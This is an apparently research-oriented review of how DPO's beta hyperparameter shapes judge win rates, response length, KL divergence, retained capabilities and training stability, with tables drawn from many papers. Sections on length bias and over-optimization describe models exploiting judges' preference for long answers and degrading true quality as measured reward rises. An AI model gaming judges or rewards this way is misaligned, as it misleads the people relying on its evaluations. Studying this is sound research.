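All the win rates in these sweeps come from GPT-4 models acting as judges. Qu and colleagues considered adding Arena-Hard, but OpenAI had retired the judge model used for the earlier published scores. They tried GPT-4.1 instead on the Llama 3 8B models released with the SimPO paper. The SFT model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%, with 95% confidence intervals of less than ±2 points. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, they scored 9.2% and 2.3%.

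Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2024, using Arena-Hard's recommended settings. Their Llama 3 SFT model scored 2.6% and their DPO model 17.6%. The two teams used different models but trained them in similar ways, so the judge is the most likely reason for the reversal.

If GPT-4.1 scores answers lower because of what DPO changes, it might score them higher when beta is higher, since a higher beta keeps the model closer to its SFT version. This is only a guess, because Qu and colleagues rejudged models from different training methods, not from different betas. Scoring the saved answers from an existing beta sweep with a newer judge would test it without any new training.

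## Does a lower beta make responses longer?

In early experiments with a small model and two human preference datasets, lower betas led to longer responses. Later results are mixed. In some experiments DPO left response length unchanged or reduced it, and in one sweep with a modified loss the lowest beta gave the shortest answers. If a lower beta does make responses longer, part of its advantage in win rates that aren't corrected for length may come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

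### How length enters the loss

Preference data often slightly favors longer responses. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. The source of the labels also affects response length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on preferences labeled by GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on pairs labeled by the size of the model that wrote each response.

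The loss also depends on length, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response was longer, and separately on 27,000 in which it was shorter. The first model scored 37.9% on IFEval, close to the SFT model's 37.2%, while the second scored 6.0%.

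The two subsets may differ in more than length, so Lu and colleagues repeated the runs with SamPO, their variant of DPO, which randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses before adding up the log-ratios. With SamPO, the model trained on shorter chosen responses scored 33.9%, so most of the collapse came from how DPO handles length, not from the content of those pairs.

Lu and colleagues argue that a longer chosen response inflates the reward margin and therefore contributes more to the updates. Their argument is incomplete because a pair's influence shrinks as its margin grows, though more slowly at a lower beta. Beta can change how strongly the trained model reproduces the length bias in the data or the judge, but it can't remove that bias from either.

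### A rough estimate of the effect

The formula for the optimal model shows how a small bias in the data could greatly change the length of responses. Suppose the reward rises by c for every extra token, and the lengths of the reference model's responses to a prompt are roughly normally distributed with variance V. The optimal model multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(c × length / beta), which raises the mean length by c × V / beta.

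The same c determines the length gap in the preference pairs. If two responses differ by D tokens, people choose the longer one with a probability of about 1/2 + c × D / 4, as long as c × D is small. When both responses come from the reference model, chosen responses are then longer than rejected ones by c × V tokens on average. Combining the two results gives

increase in mean length ≈ (mean chosen length − mean rejected length) / beta.

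| Dataset | Length gap in the data | Estimated increase at beta 0.5 | At 0.1 | At 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 3.9 tokens | 8 tokens | 39 tokens | 78 tokens |
| Reddit summaries | 2.7 tokens | 5 tokens | 27 tokens | 54 tokens |

By this estimate, a bias of four tokens in the dialogue data is enough to double the length of a typical response at a beta of 0.05. If chosen responses were shorter on average, the same formula would predict that a lower beta shortens responses. The estimate assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs don't do, so it is better for judging the effect's direction and rough size than for predicting token counts.

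### What Park and colleagues measured

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogues and on the summaries with betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, using the default settings of the original DPO code, and sampled 256 answers from each model. On both datasets, average length rose as beta fell. They plot the lengths but don't give a number for each beta. They describe DPO's answers as twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of lengths in the training data.

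In a dialogue run at a beta of 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

In two runs with the same Pythia model, Lu and colleagues got responses longer than the rough estimate. At a beta of 0.5, Reddit summaries averaged 54 tokens, compared with an estimate of about 43 (the average chosen summary plus the estimated increase). At 0.05, dialogue answers averaged 250 tokens, compared with an estimate of about 158. They stopped generation at 256 tokens, so many of these answers probably hit the limit and would otherwise have been longer. Such a low limit can hide differences between betas.

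Park and colleagues also showed that a low beta doesn't have to produce long answers. They added a length term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × m + alpha × (n_c − n_r)),

where n_c and n_r are again the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, and alpha is a positive number. When the chosen response is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from that pair. With this term, models trained at a beta of 0.05 wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at 0.5, but had higher win rates and had moved further from the reference model. KL divergence and length were only weakly correlated across the runs. The extra distance that a low beta allows can therefore go into changes other than length.

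### When responses stay the same or get shorter

The starting model can matter as much as the data. Lu and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback for three epochs at a beta of 0.1. On AlpacaEval 2, answers from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model grew from 262 to 372 tokens, while those from Llama 3 8B Instruct went from 421 to 422. Lu and colleagues attribute Llama's stable answer length to its earlier training, which already included preference optimization. However, they also trained Llama at a lower learning rate, 4e-7 instead of 1e-6, which could explain part of the difference.

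DPO can also shorten answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), it reduced the average Arena-Hard response from 1,254 to 921 tokens when training started from an SFT model, and from 580 to 533 when it started from an instruct model. Win rates rose from 9.9% to 38.5% in the first case and from 37.6% to 54.0% in the second. These results aren't broken down by beta, but they show that moving away from the reference doesn't always make responses longer.

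Lu and colleagues reported token counts for each beta in a sweep of SamPO, the variant that compares equal numbers of tokens. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback for one epoch at a learning rate of 4e-7, with one run per beta. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| Beta | Mean length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Raw as a share of length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
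| 0.01 | 317 tokens | 24.8% | 33.1% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 396 tokens | 27.6% | 30.0% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 420 tokens | 27.9% | 29.1% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 422 tokens | 28.2% | 28.5% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 424 tokens | 26.7% | 26.7% | 100% |

In this sweep, a lower beta made responses shorter. The drop at 0.01 is far too large to be noise, since three seeds of a multi-round version of SamPO differed by at most 6 tokens and about one point in win rate. The three highest betas left length close to its starting value of 421 tokens. Ordinary DPO might have behaved differently on the same pairs, because SamPO removes much of the advantage that longer chosen responses have in the loss. Even so, the sweep fits the view that the loss and the data determine whether responses grow or shrink, and beta determines by how much.

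It also shows that length can change which beta looks best. The raw win rate is highest at a beta of 0.3 and lowest at 0.01, while the length-controlled win rate is highest at 0.01. Some of the raw scores are too close to separate, but the reversal between 0.01 and 0.3 is clear.

### What raw win rates suggest about ordinary DPO

Qu and colleagues' beta sweep on Llama 3 8B provides indirect evidence for ordinary DPO. Both raw and length-controlled win rates were highest at a beta of 0.01.

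| Beta | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Raw as a share of length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.7% | 19.2% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 10.4% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 8.7% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 8.3% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 3.9% | 6.6% | 59% |
| SFT model, no DPO | 3.7% | 6.8% | 54% |

A lower beta seems to have made responses longer in this sweep. The length correction raises a model's score when its answers are shorter than those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. At a beta of 0.8, the raw win rate is only 59% of the corrected one, close to the SFT model's 54%, which suggests that the answers stayed short. At 0.01, the two rates are nearly equal, so the answers were probably much closer in length to the baseline's.

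This is an inference, because Qu and colleagues don't report response lengths. The SamPO sweep supports it, since the same share rose steadily with measured length, from 75% at 317 tokens to 100% at 424. But the share also depends on how strongly length affected the judge's choices for each model, so it can't be converted into a token count. Noise in the win rates makes the shares at neighboring betas hard to tell apart, so the contrast between 0.01 and 0.8 is more reliable.

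Length explains little of the gain from lowering beta here. Lowering beta from 0.8 to 0.01 raised the raw win rate by 13.8 points and the length-controlled win rate by 12.6 points. The effect of length is larger in relative terms, because the raw win rate rose 4.5-fold and the length-controlled win rate rose 2.9-fold.

### Length also affects KL divergence

Longer answers can make a model appear to have moved further from its reference, because KL divergence per response is a sum over tokens. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium. They trained on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, and tested on Anthropic's dialogues. For DPO, they combined five betas from 0.01 to 0.5 with several learning rates from 1e-6 to 2e-5 and either one or three epochs. They capped answers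 at 256 tokens and used a reward model to judge them.

The best DPO model averaged 119.8 tokens per answer, had a KL divergence of 55.0, and beat the SFT model 60.7% of the time. By comparison, the best length-normalized model wrote answers 15.9% shorter and had a 26.0% lower KL divergence, while the best SimPO model wrote answers 22.9% shorter and had a 20.7% lower KL divergence. Both had slightly higher win rates than the DPO model, so its longer answers brought no advantage with this judge.

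If the KL figures are averages per response, dividing them by mean length gives about 0.46 nats per token for DPO, 0.40 for length-normalized DPO and 0.47 for SimPO. SimPO's lower divergence than DPO would then come entirely from its shorter responses. The same problem can arise when comparing betas, so it is useful to report KL per token as well whenever response lengths differ.

The grid doesn't show directly whether a lower beta lengthens responses, because Ahrabian and colleagues plot length for the best 1%, 10% and 25% of runs instead of for each beta. In their plots of score by beta, lower betas reached higher scores but with more variation between runs, and they recommend 0.05 as the best balance. Length normalization didn't guarantee short answers, since length-normalized DPO produced more very long answers than ordinary DPO among the best 25% of runs.

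### How much of the learned preference is about length?

A model can write much longer answers even if length explains only a small part of what it has learned to prefer. Researchers measure that part by fitting a line that predicts a response's log-ratio from its length, then calculating R², the share of the variation in log-ratios that the line accounts for. Multiplying every log-ratio by beta doesn't change R², so any difference in R² between models trained with different betas reflects what they learned.

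Park and colleagues made this calculation for models trained at a beta of 0.1. Length and reward were barely related in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward for the models' own answers. This stronger link may be why measured lengths exceeded the rough estimate above, which assumes that the link in the preference data also holds for new answers.

Higher betas, which keep a model closer to its reference, seem to make length a larger part of the learned preference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They tested seven betas, training for one epoch with batches of 128 pairs and a learning rate of 5e-7. Length explained more of the learned preference (a higher R²) in the smallest model,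 and at every size when the model stayed closer to its reference. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or little room to move relies more on simple features such as length.

This is consistent with the finding that lower betas produced longer answers on the same dataset. As an invented example, suppose the log-ratio rises by 0.01 nats per additional token at a high beta and 0.04 at a low one, and response lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens. Length then contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 nats at the high beta and 2 nats at the low one. If all other features together contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 nats at the high beta and 4 nats at the low one, length explains 50% of the variance at the high beta but only 20% at the low one. Under the earlier assumption of normally distributed lengths, mean length would still rise by 25 tokens at the high beta and 100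 at the low one.

Controlling length doesn't stop a very low beta from lowering win rates. When the 2024 paper added Park and colleagues' length term to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, win rates still fell once the models had moved too far from the reference model. The term even lowered win rates for models that had stayed close to the reference.

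## What happens to knowledge, reasoning and formatting skills as beta changes?

After DPO, a model can win more chat comparisons but get worse at arithmetic or at writing valid JSON. Beta is often expected to control this tradeoff, because a lower beta lets the model move further from its reference model, which should improve its chat answers but make it lose some earlier skills.

Much of the support for this expectation comes from reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, and not on the training algorithm. No one yet knows why a larger divergence causes more forgetting. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 in Qwen3 1.7B. The largest weight limited the model's improvement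 on chat, while the smallest made it worse at mathematics.

In DPO, beta constrains the model less directly, so the same trade-off may not appear. If it does, capability scores should peak at a higher beta and a lower learning rate than chat scores do.

### Where chat and capability scores peak

Every model in the grid that Mahadik and colleagues ran has both chat scores and scores on fixed capability tests, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives the best learning rate and beta for each group of benchmarks.

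| Model | Best for chat | Best for capabilities | Learning rate, capabilities relative to chat | Beta, capabilities relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | half | 4 times |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6, 0.01 | 2 times | half |
| Qwen3 4B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 5 times | same |
| Qwen3 8B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 10 times | same |
| Qwen3 14B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 10 times | 2 times |
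| Llama 3.2 1B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | half | same |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 2 times | same |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1e-6, 0.02 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 4 times | same |

For six of the eight models, capability scores peaked at a higher learning rate than chat scores, the opposite of what the forgetting account predicts. The best beta differed little between the two sets of scores. It was the same for five models, higher for capability scores in two, and lower in one.

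Some of that agreement on beta comes from the uneven grid, since only one beta was tested at the learning rate that gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model its best chat result. The 8-billion-parameter grid had all three betas at every learning rate, and 0.01 was still best for both chat and capabilities. The Llama grids give the fairest comparison, because learning rate and beta both varied by a factor of four. For all three Llama models, chat and capabilities had the same best beta but different best learning rates.

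Beta and learning rate therefore aren't interchangeable, even though both should affect how far training moves a model. Within this grid, changing the learning rate shifted the balance between chat and capabilities more than moving beta between 0.01 and 0.04 did. This seems to conflict with the view in *3D-Properties* that the learning rate matters less than beta. But the betas cover a narrow range, and with one seed per setting, the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 for the 14-billion-parameter model could be chance. The trade-off might still appear between betas of 0.1 and 0.001.

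Capability scores may peak at higher learning rates because DPO can teach skills as well as erase them. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) collected new responses from 16 models to prompts from the preference dataset that Mahadik and colleagues used, then trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on pairs of these responses. Its average score on 15 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following rose from 39.0 to 48.5. Training on the preferred responses alone raised it only to 42.7. If the pairs teach skills like these, moving further from the reference can raise capability scores, at least up to a point.

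### The fixed tests disagree with one another

The ranking of settings also varies more between capability benchmarks than between chat-quality benchmarks. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the settings by each benchmark and calculated the rank correlation between every two benchmarks in a group. A correlation of 1 means the settings rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and −1 means the orders are reversed.

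| Qwen3 model | Mean correlation, chat benchmarks | Mean correlation, fixed tests | Standard deviation across pairs of fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.58 |

Noise could explain why the average correlations between tests are low. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, has only 198 questions here, so a score near 30% has a standard error of more than three points. But noise doesn't explain why the correlations vary so much. If the tests' rankings of the 17 settings tried at 14 billion parameters were unrelated, the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.25, less than half the observed 0.58. Some pairs of the fixed tests must therefore rank the settings very similarly, while other pairs tend to rank them in opposite orders.

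*SmolTulu* (2024) reports a similar split in a model with fewer than two billion parameters. Scores on GSM8K and ARC's science questions improved with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, while scores on HellaSwag and IFEval improved with a lower one. Although this result concerns that ratio rather than beta, it shows that a setting that helps arithmetic can hurt instruction following. A single "best beta for capabilities" averages across tests that conflict in this way, so adding or dropping a test could change it.

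The disagreement also affects the overall score in the Qwen3 grid, because standardized scores from conflicting tests partly cancel when averaged. For the 14-billion-parameter model, treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones gives a standard deviation across settings of √((1 − 6 × 0.10) / 7), or about 0.24, for the average of the seven fixed tests, and √((1 + 3 × 0.63) / 4), or about 0.85, for the average of the four chat benchmarks. By this estimate, the chat benchmarks move the overall score about twice as much as the fixed tests, even though the fixed tests carry seven elevenths of the weight. This may be why the best overall pair for that model is also the best chat pair.

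Mahadik and colleagues scored five of the seven fixed tests by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to ready-made answers, so the model writes nothing. Only GSM8K and IFEval require it to generate text, and only IFEval uses the chat format the model was trained on. A model could lose a skill in conversation while still giving the right ready-made answer the highest probability. The grid's only evidence about formatting comes from IFEval.

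### Recipes that report capability scores at several betas

The clearest support for the common expectation comes from SmolLM3. Hugging Face found that betas below 0.1 left the model worse than it was after SFT. Nearly all the benchmarks in the evaluation suite test capabilities: competition mathematics, coding, science questions, instruction following, multilingual knowledge, tool use and finding information in long texts. But Hugging Face reported averages for the beta sweep, so it is unclear which of these skills suffered. It also used the APO-zero loss rather than DPO.

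Leng and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown. They mainly study training on several responses per prompt at once, but they also ran DPO with single pairs at four betas on an SFT version of Gemma 3 4B. They trained for one epoch (1,139 updates) with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 1e-6. The loss was length-normalized, so their betas of 2 to 15 correspond to ordinary betas of about 0.007 to 0.05 when both responses are 300 tokens long. They also added a likelihood term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable.

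The next table shows percentage scores at the end of training. MATH500 contains competition-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The average covers these four tests and nine others.

| Run | MATH500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 35.6 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 62.5 | 27.9 |
| Beta 2 | 40.8 | 20.6 | 33.5 | 59.5 | 31.3 |
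| Beta 5 | 39.8 | 22.1 | 34.5 | 65.2 | 32.4 |
| Beta 10 | 40.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 32.8 |
| Beta 15 | 36.2 | 26.9 | 36.0 | about 67 | about 32 |
| Beta 2, no likelihood term | 26.0 | 25.8 | 31.9 | 56.4 | 24.1 |

Instruction following changed with beta as expected. On IFEval, the model scored three points below its SFT version at the lowest beta, 2, and four points above it at the highest, 10. This seven-point difference is probably real, because IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about two points. Mathematics, if anything, got worse at high beta. The MATH500 score was lowest at the highest beta, but a gap of four or five points on 500 problems could be noise.

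With the likelihood term, beta made little difference to the average score. The four averages lie within 1.5 points of one another, and all are well above the SFT model's. Removing the term at a beta of 2 lowered the average by more than seven points, to below the SFT model's. Leng and colleagues ran single-pair DPO on Gemma without the term only at that beta, so a higher beta might have prevented some of the drop. The term may also hide part of beta's effect, because it keeps the chosen responses probable whatever beta is.

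A repeat of the sweep used a loss that compares the average of several preferred responses with the average of several rejected ones. The final average score was 29.7 at a beta of 2, 30.4 at 5, 30.9 at 10 and 31.3 at 15. This steady rise supports the idea that a higher beta protects capabilities, but the scores span less than two points, and each beta had only one run.

The form of the loss can matter more than the value of beta. *Tulu 3* compared methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model, and only length-normalized DPO raised the average benchmark score above the starting model's.

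### Is there a narrow band where logic improves?

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a much more dramatic account, comparing changes in beta to phase transitions in physics. Pollanen trained three base models that had not gone through SFT, Mistral 7B, LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, at 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run used LoRA and AdamW with a learning rate of 5e-5. Runs lasted 200 steps with batches of four, so each used 800 pairs, from a preference dataset that the paper doesn't name.

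To measure capabilities, Pollanen wrote 14 test items: three on logic, three on arithmetic, four on format, two on resisting false claims and two on negated questions. Each item's score is the log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, so it is positive when the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability per token. Here are the averages for Mistral, from one run per beta.

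| Beta | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 4.25 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 2.34 | −0.62 | 3.59 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | 2.75 | −0.13 | 5.12 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 2.68 | −0.52 | 3.88 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 2.66 | −1.11 | 3.75 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 3.61 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 2.71 | −1.00 | 3.83 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | 2.75 | −0.90 | 3.66 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | 2.72 | −1.09 | 3.67 |
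| 0.015 | −0.04 | 2.68 | −1.14 | 3.48 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 2.67 | −1.17 | 3.17 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 2.65 | −1.24 | 2.47 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | 2.02 |

The logic score is positive only at betas of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen interprets this as a narrow band in which the model's logic reorganizes, with sharp edges that an ordinary sweep could miss. LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative, even when Pollanen varied its learning rate twentyfold at three of the betas. Qwen1.5 changed smoothly with beta.

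Random variation between runs is too large to show exactly where logic scores rise and fall as beta changes. At a beta of 0.006, five Mistral runs with different seeds had a variance of 0.016 in logic score, or a standard deviation of about 0.13. Every score for betas from 0.008 to 0.020 is within about 1.3 standard deviations of zero, so which ones are positive may be mostly luck. Scores at both ends of the sweep are too low for noise to easily explain. It is plausible that scores are higher across a broad range of betas, from about 0.006 to 0.02, but the results don't establish a narrower range.

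Pollanen treats the variation itself as evidence of a transition, because Mistral's variance was 27 times LLaMA-2's for logic and more than 2,000 times for resisting false claims. These ratios are so large partly because LLaMA-2's scores hardly varied. Pollanen also cites a 37% fall in the step-to-step fluctuation of the preference margin between betas of 0.008 and 0.009. But the final margin also fell by about 32%, from 7.3 to 5.0, so smaller margins could explain most of that drop.

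More seriously, the logic score averages only three items. At a beta of 0.010, two syllogisms scored −0.62 and 2.38, and a question about ordering scored −1.62. Across the sweep, Mistral favored the correct answer on one syllogism at every beta, on the other only at 0.001, and on the ordering question at none. It therefore got one of three right throughout the supposed band. Its best result, two of three, came at 0.001, the beta with the lowest average score.

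The format scores have a similar weakness, since a single question accounts for the negative average at a beta of 0.010. It scored −4.48, while the other three scored between −0.04 and 0.56. Still, format and negation scores generally fell as beta rose, the reverse of the common expectation. This is hard to interpret without scores for the untrained models, which the tables don't include. With AdamW, the lowest beta should usually change the model most, although Pollanen treats it as the one that changes the model least. The high format score at 0.0005 could therefore be an effect of training rather than a skill the model already had.

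Pollanen also contrasts the logic items with GSM8K, on which Mistral scored highest at a beta of 0.02. The paper calls the logic scores at that beta strongly negative and concludes that benchmarks can hide a loss of reasoning. But its table gives the logic score at 0.02 as −0.02, the fourth highest of the 13, so this comparison gives no reason to distrust GSM8K.

### The −0.91 correlation in LLaMA-2

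Across the 13 betas, LLaMA-2 models that ended training with larger preference margins tended to have lower logic scores (correlation −0.91). Pollanen warns that choosing the run with the largest margin may mean choosing a model that reasons worse. The warning is sensible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

Beta differs between all 13 runs, so it may cause the changes in both quantities. If the margin is the logged reward margin, it includes beta as a factor. Dividing by beta then converts Mistral's margins of 1.4 at a beta of 0.0005 and 8.3 at 0.1 into log-ratio margins of 2,800 and 83 nats. The run with the smaller logged margin would therefore have moved much further from the reference model on its training pairs.

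A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a loss. Pollanen describes LLaMA-2's logic scores as flat, and the variance between seeds was only 0.0006, so even a small trend could produce a correlation near −1. Yet *Capability Traps in DPO* (2026), the version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes one model's logic ability as falling sharply as the preference score rose. For Mistral, the correlation between margin and logic was 0.27, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model even in this experiment.

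### Does early training at a high beta do lasting harm?

Pollanen's most practical claim is that a model trained first at a high beta doesn't recover when beta is lowered. To test this, Pollanen trained Mistral either for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01 or for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01, using five seeds for each schedule.

| Skill | 200 steps at 0.01 | 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | p-value |
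|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

All three averages were lower after the two-stage training. But those runs had twice as many steps, and Pollanen didn't run a control with 400 steps at a beta of 0.01. The extra training could account for the entire drop, since it can harm a model even when beta stays the same.

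The extra steps also seem the more likely cause. A beta of 0.02 is only twice 0.01 and still a fifth of the usual 0.1. In the main sweep, 200 steps at 0.02 gave almost the same logic score as 200 steps at 0.01. With AdamW, the higher beta should also keep the model slightly closer to its reference during the first stage, so it is unlikely to have caused lasting damage.

The statistical evidence is modest as well. Pollanen also ran a rank-based test on the logic result, which makes fewer assumptions, and got a p-value of 0.0625. That is the lowest value this test can produce with five pairs of runs, but it is still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The single runs are also unreliable. At a beta of 0.01, the score for resisting false claims was 1.25 in the main sweep's single run but averaged −0.75 across five seeds.

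The two versions of the paper report different lasting losses. The January preprint stresses logic and formatting, while *Capability Traps in DPO* reports damage to mathematics and formatting. Formatting is the only loss in both, so it is the most likely to be a real effect of the two-stage training, though either beta or the extra steps could have caused it.

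## How does beta affect training stability and the number of epochs a run can take?

A lower beta tends to shorten the useful length of a run, because the model keeps changing with each further pass through the data. The clearest evidence dates from 2024, when low-beta runs on small models reached their highest win rates within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. Models trained with very low betas have also produced unusable text. Gradient spikes are a separate problem, and the evidence suggests that the learning rate causes them.

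### Why extra epochs matter more at a low beta

A preference pair keeps influencing the updates until its log-ratio margin is comparable to 1/beta, so extra epochs have more effect at a low beta. If the first epoch raises a pair's margin to 30 nats, the sigmoid factor in its gradient in the second epoch is 9% of its starting value at a beta of 0.1 and 85% at 0.01.

A simple model of one pair shows how this adds up. Suppose the margin first rises by v nats per epoch at every beta, as AdamW roughly ensures, and then slows in proportion to the sigmoid factor. With t as the number of epochs,

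dm/dt = 2 × v × sigmoid(−beta × m),

and integrating gives

beta × m + exp(beta × m) − 1 = 2 × beta × v × t.

The next table shows the solution for an initial rate of 50 nats per epoch. The rate is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on its exact value.

| Beta | Margin after 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs | Added by the third epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 nats | 29 nats | 33 nats | 4 nats |
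| 0.01 | 44 nats | 79 nats | 107 nats | 28 nats |
| 0.001 | 49 nats | 98 nats | 145 nats | 47 nats |

Once the margin is well above 1/beta, doubling the number of epochs adds only about 0.69/beta nats to it, or 7 nats at a beta of 0.1. In real runs at high beta, the margin's growth probably slows less than this, because AdamW rescales small gradients and training on one pair also changes the margins of other pairs.

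With plain SGD, the length of a run can change which beta moves the model further. In Kruzhilov's six-epoch SGD sweep, a beta of 0.01 had moved the model further than 0.002 after three epochs, but by the end 0.002 had moved it further. The stopping-threshold model explains this reversal without assuming that training was unstable.

### When both responses become less likely

The margin can widen even when the chosen response becomes less likely. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 20 nats and that of the rejected one by 60, the margin is 40 nats. The loss is the same as if the chosen response had gained 40 nats and the rejected one had not changed. This can happen at any beta, because beta multiplies only the difference. But a lower beta requires a larger margin to fit a preference, which leaves more room for both log-probabilities to fall.

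Some fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses is normal. In their 2024 paper on over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues explain that SFT usually trains the reference model on the chosen responses, so these resemble the reference model's own samples. Averaged over such samples, log(π / π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so any movement away from the reference makes the chosen responses less likely on average. Interconnects also described falling rewards during DPO as normal in 2023.

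In the 2024 summarization runs, win rates rose as the chosen responses became less likely, then dropped once their probability had fallen past a certain point. Stopping a run as soon as the probabilities start to fall would probably be too early.

The DPO loss doesn't control which responses gain the lost probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The data has one label for A over B and one for B over A. At every positive beta, the loss is then lowest whenever A and B stay equally likely. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 therefore give the same loss as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, even though C never appears in the data.

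Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a toy experiment. They trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a decision tree, using a single preference pair and betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Much of the probability moved to paths outside the data, with similar trends at all three betas. DPO's results also varied noticeably between repeated runs at a beta of 0.1. This kind of drift can therefore occur without a low beta, at least when data are this scarce.

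### When win rates peak

Researchers knew about over-optimization from RLHF before DPO existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels. They then measured how the gold score changed as they optimized against the second model. Too much optimization against an imperfect reward model can lower true quality even as the measured reward rises.

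The 2024 experiments showed that the same thing happens with DPO, which wasn't obvious because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. These were the same Pythia summarization runs that linked response length to beta, with seven betas at each of three model sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Besides DPO, Rafailov and colleagues tested IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts.

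For all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the final KL divergence increased. When win rates peaked during the epoch depended on beta. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with low betas did best within the first 25% of the epoch, after which win rates fell while KL divergence kept rising. The smaller models behaved similarly.

With about 92,000 pairs and batches of 128, an epoch is roughly 719 updates, so the peak, a quarter of the way through, came by about update 180. The learning rate was warming up for the first 150 updates, so these runs reached their best results after at most about 30 updates at the full learning rate.

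Model size and the loss function also mattered. At the same betas, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models and began to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to decline, and its 6.9-billion-parameter models declined little or not at all. This is consistent with IPO's squared loss, which has its minimum at a finite margin, so further passes pull a pair's margin back if it overshoots.

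Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from the earlier work on RLHF. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and a and b for fitted constants, it is

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d).

The formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.72 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. It had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve more strongly than they support this particular formula.

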